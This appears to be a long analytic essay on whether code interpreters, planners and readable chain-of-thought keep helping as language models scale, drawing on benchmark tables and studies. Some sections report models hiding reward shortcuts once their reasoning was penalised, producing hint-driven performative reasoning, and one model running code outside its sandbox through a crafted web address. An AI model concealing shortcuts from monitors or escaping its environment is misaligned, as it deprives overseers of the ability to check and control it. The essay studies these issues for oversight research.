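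Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, make a stronger claim about tasks in which a model must track a changing state exactly. They think the error rate per step rises with depth because of a limit in attention, the mechanism that lets a Transformer use earlier tokens. In their main test, a model has to turn one arrangement of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours.

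GPT-4o's estimated error rate at step d is 0.02 + 0.001d. With a constant error rate of 2%, the model would have even odds of completing 34 steps. The rising rate cuts this to about 22. Across 12 models, the depth at which accuracy fell to 50% was between 19 and 31 steps. It was 20 steps for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 28 for one with 70 billion, and it rose from 19 to 28 between Qwen models of similar sizes. In one formula that fits these four results, this depth is proportional to the number of parameters to the power 0.16, so doubling the depth would take about 76 times as many parameters. Giving the models an exact solver raised accuracy on the deeper puzzles from 17–42% to 76–94%.

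If that formula held for much larger models, exact tools would keep their advantage for a long time. However, there are several reasons not to rely on it:

- Four models are very few for a scaling law, and the longest horizon of all belonged to o3-mini, which is smaller than o3. Guo and colleagues put this down to its reasoning strategy, which training can change.
- They measured how widely attention spreads as the chain grows, but this accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They did not separately measure the mechanism that would have to explain the rest.
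- Their evidence that training cannot remove the limit comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. Training it on 5,000 worked solutions raised accuracy by 0.9 points.
- The solver finds the whole sequence of swaps, so the comparison combines the benefit of exact execution with that of search. The researchers describe the gap as an upper bound on the benefit of tools.

GPT-5's long sums also show that a horizon of about 30 steps does not apply to every task with many exact steps.

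### More problems within a token budget

Written working introduces errors and also takes up space. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) prove two theorems about what a model can do with an interpreter but not with text alone.

One theorem concerns the outputs that a model produces with at least some minimum probability. A model with a tool can ignore the tool, so in principle it loses none of these outputs. To show that it also gains some, Lin and Xu imagine a problem whose solution includes the output of a black box. The box returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input recurs. A model with access to the box can look up the string, while a text-only model has to guess and succeeds with probability 2^-m, or about one in a million for 20 bits.

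The proof is valid, but it has little to do with exact calculation, because the tool supplies the contents of the box, which no amount of reasoning could reveal. The box is an idealised version of a cryptographic hash function, but a model could in principle compute a real one without the tool.

The theorem about token budgets bears more directly on scale. Lin and Xu count an algorithm as feasible if the model has some chance of carrying it out within B tokens. The budget includes the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes into or out of the tool. Their argument goes as follows:

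1. A text-only model has to write out the steps of the algorithm, so its token cost grows with the size of the problem.
2. A program that repeats those steps in a loop stays about the same length.
3. For any budget, there is therefore a problem size at which the written version no longer fits and the program does.

Suppose a model needs 20 tokens to check one number and has a budget of a million tokens. It can check 50,000 numbers by writing out each check, while a loop written in a few dozen tokens of code can check ten million. A budget ten times larger would only raise the model's limit to 500,000. The model could also save tokens by doing several steps in one forward pass, but the number of steps is limited by its opaque serial depth, the longest computation it can do between two readable points.

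The theorem compares two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, which need not be the best one for the problem. A text-only model can add the whole numbers from 1 to ten million by multiplying 10,000,000 by 10,000,001 and halving the result. A more capable model will probably know more of these shortcuts. The program's length also stays constant only if the model does not have to type in the data. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns can have a million coefficients, so the program has to read them from a file or generate them. Lin and Xu also do not count the interpreter's running time. Tools keep some advantage at any finite budget, but possibly only on problems with no practical use.

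Their experiments suggest that the advantage extends to useful problems. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems. A version trained to use Python solved 15.4% of the problems that the text-only model could not, and failed on 1.8% that the text-only model solved. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, found that the average gain from repeated tool calls grew from 3.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter model to 15.2 points for a 235-billion-parameter model. However, tools lowered physics scores at every size.

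### Interpreters and the bitter lesson

A Python interpreter contains very little of the subject knowledge that Sutton warns against. It can run a chess program or a tax calculation, and use as much computation as the program needs. By Sutton's criteria, the bitter lesson therefore supports using interpreters as well as search.

Stockfish, like the Go programs, still uses search but no longer relies on hand-coded knowledge. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Stockfish now pairs a neural network with a tree of allowable moves.

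Sutton is still sceptical of hybrids, and says in the same article that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". This objection applies more strongly to hand-written rules about the world than to an interpreter, which nobody designed for the specific problem.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for thirty years for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he counts any language model that runs Python as an example, and quotes the AI researcher François Chollet in support. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that recent progress came from data and not from "people putting programs inside". Marcus replies that OpenAI did put programs inside when it gave its models a code interpreter.

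Much of Marcus's case comes from a chart that xAI presented at the launch of Grok 4. It showed that on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, extra training brought smaller and smaller improvements, while tools raised scores substantially. This is good evidence that tools helped a leading model in 2025, but much weaker evidence that they will keep helping, because a flattening score does not show how much extra compute would match the benefit of a tool. Marcus notes that the chart did not make the units of compute clear, so nobody could use it to estimate a compute-equivalent gain.

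In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus makes a similar argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, which Marcus compares to classical symbolic AI. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. But large programs usually contain many if-then branches, and their presence does not show how much they contribute to Claude Code's performance. Measuring that would require varying the model and the scaffold separately.

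The term "neurosymbolic" also covers designs with very different prospects. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions about their positions. Mao told Scientific American that a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that the hybrid needed a tenth as many. This saving matters less to a developer with plenty of data. Marcus cites a hybrid planner that used almost 100 times less energy than the neural system it was compared with, but concedes that its designers built it for a specific purpose. Both systems rely more than a general interpreter does on the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton criticises.

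Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, expects even general symbolic reasoning to become less important inside AI systems. Sun argues that explicit reasoning makes up for information missing from a simplified picture of the world. For example, human drivers need traffic lights because they cannot track every vehicle at a junction, but self-driving cars with a rich enough picture might not need them. People would then use symbols mainly to specify and check what machines do.

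This may be right about traffic, but it does not apply well to exact calculation. In a long multiplication, the two numbers fully determine the answer, and the difficulty lies in carrying out the steps. Sun allows that systems will keep using symbols where they bring a computational advantage, and the error-compounding argument implies that they bring one in long calculations.

### Built-in tools and learned use

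Marcus is only half right when he writes that developers are building in the capacity to use tools "rather than learning it". People wrote the interpreter, but models learn when to call it and what to run. Lambert's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes tool use as "a trained skill" that developers teach with the same general methods as other skills, including reinforcement learning. PAL, a 2022 system, used program-aided reasoning in a fixed pattern. By 2025, Lambert notes, OpenAI's o3 was making several tool calls while reasoning.

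Lin and Xu also found that pushing a model to use tools in a particular way does not always improve results. Their model tended to reason at length before it called Python. When they added a training incentive for earlier calls, the first call came, on average, about 1,000 tokens into the response instead of about 4,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark stayed about the same. A supporter of the bitter lesson can therefore accept that interpreters will last and still expect hand-written rules about when to use them to disappear.

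Even if a tool remains useful as models scale, the rest of the system need not be readable. People can inspect the code a model runs, but not necessarily the reasons for running it. A model could in principle do most of its reasoning in internal vectors and write only a short script.

Even written reasoning can become less informative when a model has tools. Megagon Labs' *Tool-Induced Myopia in LLMs* (2026) reports that tools raised the accuracy of final answers by up to 19.3 points but made the reasoning worse, because models often used a tool's output in place of an argument. Such reasoning may still be easy to read, but it gives people less to check. The paper also reports that training models to treat tool results as evidence within a longer argument improved both accuracy and reasoning, so the loss may come from how developers train models to use tools.

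## The view that the structure stays useful but stops being readable

A design can also keep its performance advantage but lose its readability. Outside language models, for example, MuZero's search still improves its play but is less readable than AlphaZero's. Language models may likewise continue to do better when they write out intermediate steps, while people learn less from reading those steps.

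### What training rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model writes reasoning and answers for many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the text that led to correct answers more likely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that in this set-up the reasoning affects the reward only through the answer. Training therefore keeps whatever written steps help, whether or not anyone can follow them, much as it does with the numbers inside the network. According to the paper, this also has an advantage, because reasoning that nobody rewards for looking good may reveal things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

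Suppose a model reasons in ordinary English 99% of the time and in a private shorthand 1% of the time. Each round of training reweights the two styles in proportion to how often they lead to a correct answer. If both succeed 80% of the time, their shares don't change. If the shorthand succeeds 82% of the time, the ratio of shorthand to English grows by a factor of 82/80 = 1.025 per round, and the shorthand makes up half of all responses after ln 99 / ln 1.025, or about 186 rounds. A penalty for long responses could have the same effect even if the shorthand were no more accurate.

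Real training is messier than this invented rule, but small advantages can also add up over a long training run. Making the shorthand rarer at the start only delays the change, unless the model never tries it at all. With an initial share of 0.01%, the shorthand takes about 373 rounds to reach 50%.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why people can often learn something from a chain of thought. The first is necessity, because a calculation that exceeds a model's opaque serial depth has to go through the text, which serves as working memory. The second is propensity, because models tend to write out steps even when they don't need to. A model that can work out the café's muffin sales in a single pass will often show its working anyway. Training could remove that habit without lowering accuracy, but on hard tasks, removing the text would also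 remove the accuracy gained from it.

However, a model's need to write out its reasoning only guarantees that the text contains something useful to the model. Korbak and colleagues claim that current Transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second depends on habits that models pick up from human writing. Someone who expects readability to decline can therefore accept the first claim and doubt that the second will remain true. How many tasks still require written steps is a separate question.

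Even necessary and readable text may leave out what an observer wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) divides reasoning into several levels instead of just necessary and unnecessary, and distinguishes predicting why a model gave an answer from predicting which steps it took. For example, a model might have to write out a long cost calculation but not its reason for leaving out one of the costs.

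*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail. The text may omit the relevant information, it may present the information in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or readers may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. The paper treats omission as the most serious failure because a better reader cannot recover information that is not there.

### Drift and compression

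Before reasoning models, nearly all the training signal came from text that people had written or judged. Reinforcement learning on correct answers lacks this connection to human readers, and Korbak and colleagues worry that legibility will decline as developers use more compute for this training. They cite earlier research in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English. In tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, OpenAI's o3 used phrases such as "disclaim illusion watchers". The output of the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero model also became hard to read when its developers first scaled up its training, although they fixed this.

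Reasoning in fluent English can also become hard to follow if the model leaves out steps that it does not need to write. Roytburg and colleagues' test with small models can detect this. They used 84,396 pieces of reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests. They gave two small models, with about 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, increasingly long openings of reasoning that had led to correct answers. The model that wrote the reasoning was scored by the small models' average accuracy over all these openings, so it scored well if its reasoning helped them early on.

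Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first by this score and was among the most accurate of the 12 models, so high accuracy does not rule out useful reasoning, despite GPT-OSS-120B's low rank. The reported correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness also depends on how it is calculated. Ranking each model once by overall accuracy and once by overall usefulness, then correlating the two rankings, gives only about −0.17, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few models.

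For the effect of scale, the best comparison is between models of different sizes from the same family, which probably have similar training:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Accuracy, smaller and larger | Usefulness rank out of 12, smaller and larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 20 and 120 | 76% and 81% | 9th and 11th |
| Gemma 3 | 12 and 27 | 53% for the larger, 49% for the smaller | 7th and 8th |
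| Qwen3 | 4 and 8 | 64% and 57% | 6th and 5th |

The larger model ranks lower in two families and higher in the third. In all three, the more accurate model ranks lower, but only by one or two places. This is at most a hint that readability falls as models improve.

The length of the reasoning mattered more, with a correlation of 0.68 with usefulness. GPT-OSS-120B repeated itself least of all the models, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most repetitive. Training a model to be concise makes it cheaper to run, but may therefore remove steps that weaker readers need. Length does not explain the whole pattern, because accuracy and usefulness still had a correlation of −0.37 after the researchers controlled for length.

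Roytburg and colleagues also used small models as monitors to judge whether mathematical reasoning was correct. They scored the monitors from 0 to 1, combining the share of flagged solutions that were wrong with the share of wrong solutions that were flagged. When the researchers inserted the errors, the monitors scored 0.93 on reasoning from Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.83 on reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B. On errors the reasoning models made themselves, the scores were 0.80 and 0.47. The gap between these last two scores is harder to interpret because the errors came from problems that most of the reasoning models had failed, and those problems varied in difficulty. On science questions, usefulness did not predict the monitors' success once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest the monitors lacked the scientific knowledge to check the reasoning.

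Another result supports the claim that training does not reward readability. Reward models, which score responses during training, gave scores almost unrelated to usefulness, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.02. However, Roytburg and colleagues tested only models as readers, and people may need different things from reasoning.

### Steps that look important

Readers may also follow every sentence and still misjudge which ones mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a reasoning step in this way:

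1. Stop the model just before the step, let it finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer.
2. Do the same just after the step.
3. Subtract the first success rate from the second.

They smoothed out noise by looking for lasting changes over the whole response, and called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had shifted the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

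In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible error. The first had no effect, but the second led it to a wrong sign in a point's position, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have had little reason to pick out the second remark.

Only 1.8% of steps were consequential in responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with its extended reasoning mode off. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. The best one scored about one-ninth of the noise ceiling, the highest score that measurement uncertainty allowed. Judges trained for the task reached about half the ceiling on responses with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on responses with right answers. A trained judge with 27 billion parameters did about as well as one with 1.7 billion, which suggests that much of the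 information is missing from the text.

Some of the structure may be inside the network. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that researchers could extract a step's importance from the model's activations, even before the model wrote later steps, but could not do so accurately from the text.

The other 98% of steps may still matter. Suppose a logic problem requires an intermediate result that the model almost always works out correctly. Writing it down barely changes the chance of success, because the model would have written it anyway, but the answer may still depend on it. Du and colleagues make this point about their own measure. A sudden rise in the probability of an answer also doesn't prove that the step before it was essential. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that the earlier text may already be enough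 for the model to work out the same answer.

An experiment with hints gives better evidence of steps written for show. Du and colleagues had the 1.7-billion-parameter model, now with its extended reasoning mode on, make 100 moral judgements with and without a hint about the answer. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of the hinted responses, the hint had largely determined the answer before the model wrote its reasoning.

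Scale can have a similar effect on a fixed set of problems. The share of mathematics responses that were likely to end correctly at every point, even before the first step, rose from 25% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 39% in the 8-billion-parameter version. But on the hardest competition problems, nearly all responses still contained a consequential step. As models grow, their reasoning on the same benchmark may therefore look more like a performance simply because the problems have become easy for them.

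### Pressure on the text itself

So far, readability has declined only because nothing rewards it, but developers can also damage it by rewarding or penalising the text. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as training a model to write shorter reasoning, use a certain style or avoid offensive content. Such training might improve the model's behaviour, but it could also make the reasoning a less accurate record of how the model reaches its decisions.

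The pressure on a model's reasoning can be indirect. The same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the model to give answers that look good may change its reasoning too. If human raters see the reasoning, their opinion of it may also affect the reward. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards as another cause.

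Google had an accident of this kind in a training run, when a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

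*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% refers to how often terms related to shortcuts appeared, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run after Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause.

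These figures allow a rough calculation. Of every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and took 11 silently. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end, of which the model mentioned 80 and took 46 silently. Silent shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only 10%. Anyone who counted related terms would have thought that the model was improving, but the 61% drop in those terms would mostly mean that it wrote less about each shortcut or described it in other words.

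This is a failure of omission. The remaining text may have been easy to read, so a legibility score might not have detected the problem.

### The pull of human language

The main reply is that models learn to write from an enormous amount of human text before any reinforcement learning begins. Korbak and colleagues call the result a "natural language prior", and think it explains why models use their reasoning text much as people use language. In the shorthand example, this prior means that the shorthand starts with a very small share. If ordinary English works just as well, training doesn't favor the shorthand. Developers can also train for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* found that this improved monitorability even in models where it had deteriorated.

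This reply is convincing about current models. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a research summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that current oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems. But pretraining only sets the starting point, and later training can move a model away from it. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with 25 experts and describes readable reasoning as one of several properties likely to erode as developers scale up training. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace text altogether.

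In December 2026 the institute followed this up with results from its tests of unreleased frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This finding supports the concern about oversight more than the specific prediction of unreadable language, because monitorability also falls when a model writes down less of its reasoning.

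Testing the prediction would require measuring how much written reasoning improves performance and how readable it is at several model scales, with the same readers throughout. The scoring method in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* is easy to apply because any generally capable language model can act as the judge. But if researchers switch to a better judge for each new generation, scores could stay high while people become less able to follow the reasoning. Outside researchers also have limited access to the strongest models' reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers released only summaries of the models' reasoning.

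## Do programs and tools still help the strongest models?

If an interpreter helps because it runs steps without error, program-aided reasoning should help most on hard arithmetic and least where a model already calculates well. Experiments from 2022 fit this prediction closely. In 2026, tools still raise the scores of the strongest models, but by only a few points on the best-documented exam. Developers rarely separate the effect of running code from that of searching the web.

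### One problem as text and as code

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a few worked examples whose solutions were short Python programs. The model then wrote a similar program for each new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it.

For the café's muffin sales, which a chain of thought works out as "3 × 14 = 42, and 42 + 14 = 56", the program would look something like this:

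```
morning = 14
afternoon = 3 * morning
total = morning + afternoon
```

The interpreter, not the model, calculates 42 and 56. If the café sold 6,283,417 muffins in the morning, only the first line would change, and the interpreter would return 25,133,668. A model working in text would have to multiply a seven-digit number and then add the product to the original number, both correctly.

An interpreter cannot fix a wrong plan, as the opening example in *PAL* happens to show. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold ones back from a shop. A model reasoning in text subtracted the 6 instead of adding them, and answered 62 instead of 74. Its arithmetic was correct, so a program with the same mistake would also have returned 62.

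Gao and colleagues used the same model for both methods, OpenAI's Codex, which specialises in code. The table's error ratio is the error rate with written reasoning divided by the error rate with programs.

| Test | Written reasoning | Program | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, majority of 40 answers | 78.0% | 80.4% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
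| GSM-HARD (GSM8K with large numbers) | 23.1% | 61.2% | 38.1 | 2.0 |
| MultiArith (easier word problems) | 95.9% | 99.2% | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| Object counting | 73.0% | 96.7% | 23.7 | 8.2 |

MultiArith has one of the smallest gaps in points but one of the largest error ratios. The gap understates the effect of programs, which removed about four-fifths of the mistakes. The ratio is imprecise, though, because it compares roughly 25 mistakes with 5.

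Taking the most common of 40 written answers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.6% to 78.0%, which is higher than the accuracy of a single program. With 40 attempts each, programs were still slightly more accurate than written answers. In 2022, then, the main benefit of code on ordinary school problems was that it reached a given accuracy with less inference compute.

### Large numbers

The 38-point gap on GSM-HARD comes mostly from arithmetic. Gao and colleagues made this test by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. They compared the model's written reasoning on 25 questions before and after the change. In 16 of them the steps were nearly identical, so the larger number had not changed how the model approached the problem.

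In one question, a rink now has 9,318,738 red bumper cars but only 75 cars in total. The model set up the right subtraction for the number of yellow cars but calculated the result as −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607.

The example also shows a weakness of the test, since a rink can't have a negative number of cars. A more careful model might point this out and be marked wrong. The answer key may favour programs too, because Gao and colleagues produced the new answers by running PAL's programs with the new numbers, and worked out only 50 of the 1,319 by hand. They used programs that had answered the original question correctly, but a program can do that by luck. When they checked 25 programs, all were correct, so any bias is probably small compared with 38 points.

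### What the interpreter contributed

Exact arithmetic seems to explain only part of the gain from programs on GSM8K. Writing programs raised Codex's score by 6.4 points in Gao and colleagues' experiments, while adding a calculator to written reasoning raised it by 2.3 points in earlier experiments they cite. Comparing separate experiments is rough, but writing the solution as a program also seems to help the model organise it.

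The program helped little without something to run it. When the model had to write the program and then state the answer itself, it solved 23.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 19.7% when it answered with no working. A likely reason is that the program names its intermediate results without giving their values. For example, it contains the variable name "afternoon" but not the value 42, which written reasoning would give the model to use in the next step.

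Models also did better when the programs they wrote were readable. Gao and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names such as "bagel_cost" with single letters, which makes no difference to the interpreter. Average accuracy fell about 13 points, from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for written reasoning in the same comparison. Adding explanatory comments to the single-letter programs raised it to 69.0%.

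The two programs did the same calculation, so this is unusually direct evidence that readability itself improved performance. But it comes from one 2022 model, and a stronger model may keep track of what "c" stands for without help. If so, the program would still be useful but its readable names would be optional, much as sceptics of lasting readability expect.

### Weaker and stronger models in 2022

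Gao and colleagues also ran the GSM8K comparison on three generations of OpenAI's text-davinci models, which were mainly for ordinary language.

| Model | Written reasoning | Program | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5% | 8.6% | −17.9 | 0.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9% | 65.8% | 18.9 | 1.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3% | 69.8% | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The weakest model did better with text, probably because it could not write working programs. The next one gained nearly 19 points from programs, and the strongest gained 4.5. The benefit of programs rose and then fell as models got stronger, so a developer who tested only the first two models or only the last two would have misjudged the trend.

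Gao and colleagues emphasise a more favourable result: the relative improvement stayed about the same across three Codex models. Neither series is a clean test of scale, because the generations differed in training as well as in ability. Still, the error-compounding argument predicts a rise followed by a fall in the benefit of programs on a fixed set of short problems, because models must be able to write the programs to benefit from them, and stronger models can solve short problems without them. On coloured-object puzzles, written reasoning became less accurate as the researchers lengthened the problems by adding objects, while programs stayed close to 100%.

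### With and without tools in 2026

School word problems are now far too easy to test the leading models. Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark in the xAI chart that Marcus cites, has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects and leaves more room for improvement. Several developers have each tested the same model on it with and without tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
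|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 24.8% | 42.8% | 18.0 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1% | 40.8% | 15.7 | 1.27 |
| GLM-5 | 30.5% | 50.4% | 19.9 | 1.40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% | 51.8% | 20.3 | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 1.19 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 1.22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 1.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 1.12 |

The first four rows come from Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*, a collection of scores from February 2026. The Mythos Preview figures come from a summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the rest come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

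Among the first four models, the two that did best without tools also gained the most from them. From GLM-4.7 to its successor GLM-5, the gain rose by both measures, which fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models made better use of tools. Among the Claude models, the gain fell by both measures, as scores without tools rose by about four points while scores with tools stayed between 63.6% and 65.0%.

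This looks like the rise and fall in the text-davinci results, but the rows differ in more than model strength. Wizwand lists the first four models' scores separately from "full set" scores, so they may cover only part of the exam. With tools, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens, periodically compressing its earlier work to make room. Fable 5.1 had a limit of 1 million and no compression, so some of the fall from 7.9 to 4.1 points could come from the lower token limit.

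Chance may also have contributed to the fall from 7.0 points for Opus 5 to 4.1 for Fable 5.1. With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the fall is suggestive but not conclusive.

Faulty questions could also hold down the scores with tools. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the questions had wrong answer keys, so no model could get credit for them. The highest possible score would be 70%, and the models with tools would be close to it. If we counted only errors on the sound questions, the ratio would be 2.5 for Mythos Preview and 1.8 for Fable 5.1. Tools would then matter much more than they appear to in the table, though their contribution would still have fallen.

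OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 57.2% with tools but no score without them, so it can't show whether tools help OpenAI's current models. Fable 5.1 scored higher than 57.2% without tools, so the choice of model can matter more than access to tools.

### Code and web search

The scores on Humanity's Last Exam are also a poor measure of program-aided reasoning, because in the runs with tools, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 search the web and open pages as well as run code. Search supplies facts that the model lacks, so its benefit will shrink if newer models know more facts. An interpreter carries out steps that the model has already planned, and the benefit of that exact calculation may not shrink.

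A "search only" test might include code execution without the testers noticing if the model can open any web address. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with this kind of unrestricted access could run code by building an address that sent its own JavaScript to a public web service, which then ran the program outside Anthropic's controlled environment. Anthropic now lets the model open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

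ArXivMath, a mathematics test, comes closer to isolating the effect of code. It takes problems with definite answers from the abstracts of recent research papers. On 49 problems from June 2026, with four attempts at each, Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. Anthropic's description does not list the tools, but they presumably included code execution and not open web search, which could have found the abstract containing the answer.

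Those percentages correspond to 179 and 184 correct attempts out of 196, a difference of five. The gain in percentage points is smaller than on Humanity's Last Exam, but the error ratio is larger, at 17 mistakes to 12, or 1.4. Even if all 196 attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about as large as the difference. Anthropic also warns that the model may have seen some of the June abstracts in training, which would have raised both scores and left less room for tools to improve them.

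Both tests grade only the final answer, so they would not detect the effect Megagon Labs found, where tools raised accuracy while the quality of the reasoning fell.

### Tasks that cannot be done without tools

Much of what people now ask AI systems to do can't be done without tools. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in which a model must operate a computer through text commands, for example to run a physics simulation or speed up a program. A model that could only write an answer would score zero. Anthropic reports scores of 42.0% for Fable 5 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

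The gain from tools, calculated by subtraction, grew by 14 points on Terminal-Bench between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but shrank by 2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Both results are compatible with Fable 5.1 being a better model that needs less help to answer questions and can do more with a computer.

The subtraction is somewhat unfair to end-to-end designs, because Terminal-Bench makes tools part of the task. But people do want software written and simulations run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the example of a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the models completed in 30 hours and which needs a program to check it.

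Some strong models also build their own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra approached a set of unfamiliar games, on which it scored 99.9%. The analysis highlights the custom tools Astra built and a compact algebraic notation for describing the games. Nobody had to design those tools in advance, which fits Sutton's preference for general methods. But without a comparison run in which Astra could not build tools, it is unclear how much they helped.

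### Models against a planner

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested three models on planning problems written in a formal language and compared them with LAMA, a conventional planner that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. GPT-5, working without a planner, solved about as many of the standard problems as LAMA.

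All three models did worse when the researchers replaced the meaningful names of objects and actions with meaningless ones. LAMA treats every name as an arbitrary label, so renaming does not make its task harder. The meaningful names had evidently helped the models, as variable names had helped Codex.

GPT-5's result is a clear advance for end-to-end designs, since planning was long a standard example of what language models did badly. LAMA could still help GPT-5 if it solves problems that GPT-5 fails. Suppose a model and a planner each solve 60% of a set of problems. Combining them adds nothing if they fail on the same problems, but if their failures are independent, together they solve 84%, and a simple program can check which plan works. The gain from adding structure therefore depends on how much their failures overlap, which can't be calculated from their separate totals.

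Guo and colleagues gave models an exact solver, which helped a great deal, but those models were older and the puzzles required long, exact sequences. A current test would have to give a 2026 model the option of calling a planner on problems it sometimes fails.

### Tool calls written as code

A model usually calls a tool by writing a short record in JSON, a standard data format, that names the tool and gives its inputs. It can instead write a Python script in which each tool is a function. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared these two methods on 309 questions from BFCL v4, a tool-calling benchmark. It tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between November 2024 and July 2026.

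The title suggests a special-purpose format giving way to a general one as models improve. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with Python, and the contrast between OpenAI's oldest and newest models is striking. These are nine of the 14:

| Model | JSON | Python | Gain from Python (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | −26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | −19.8 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% | 4.6 |
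| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | 10.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | 1.6 |

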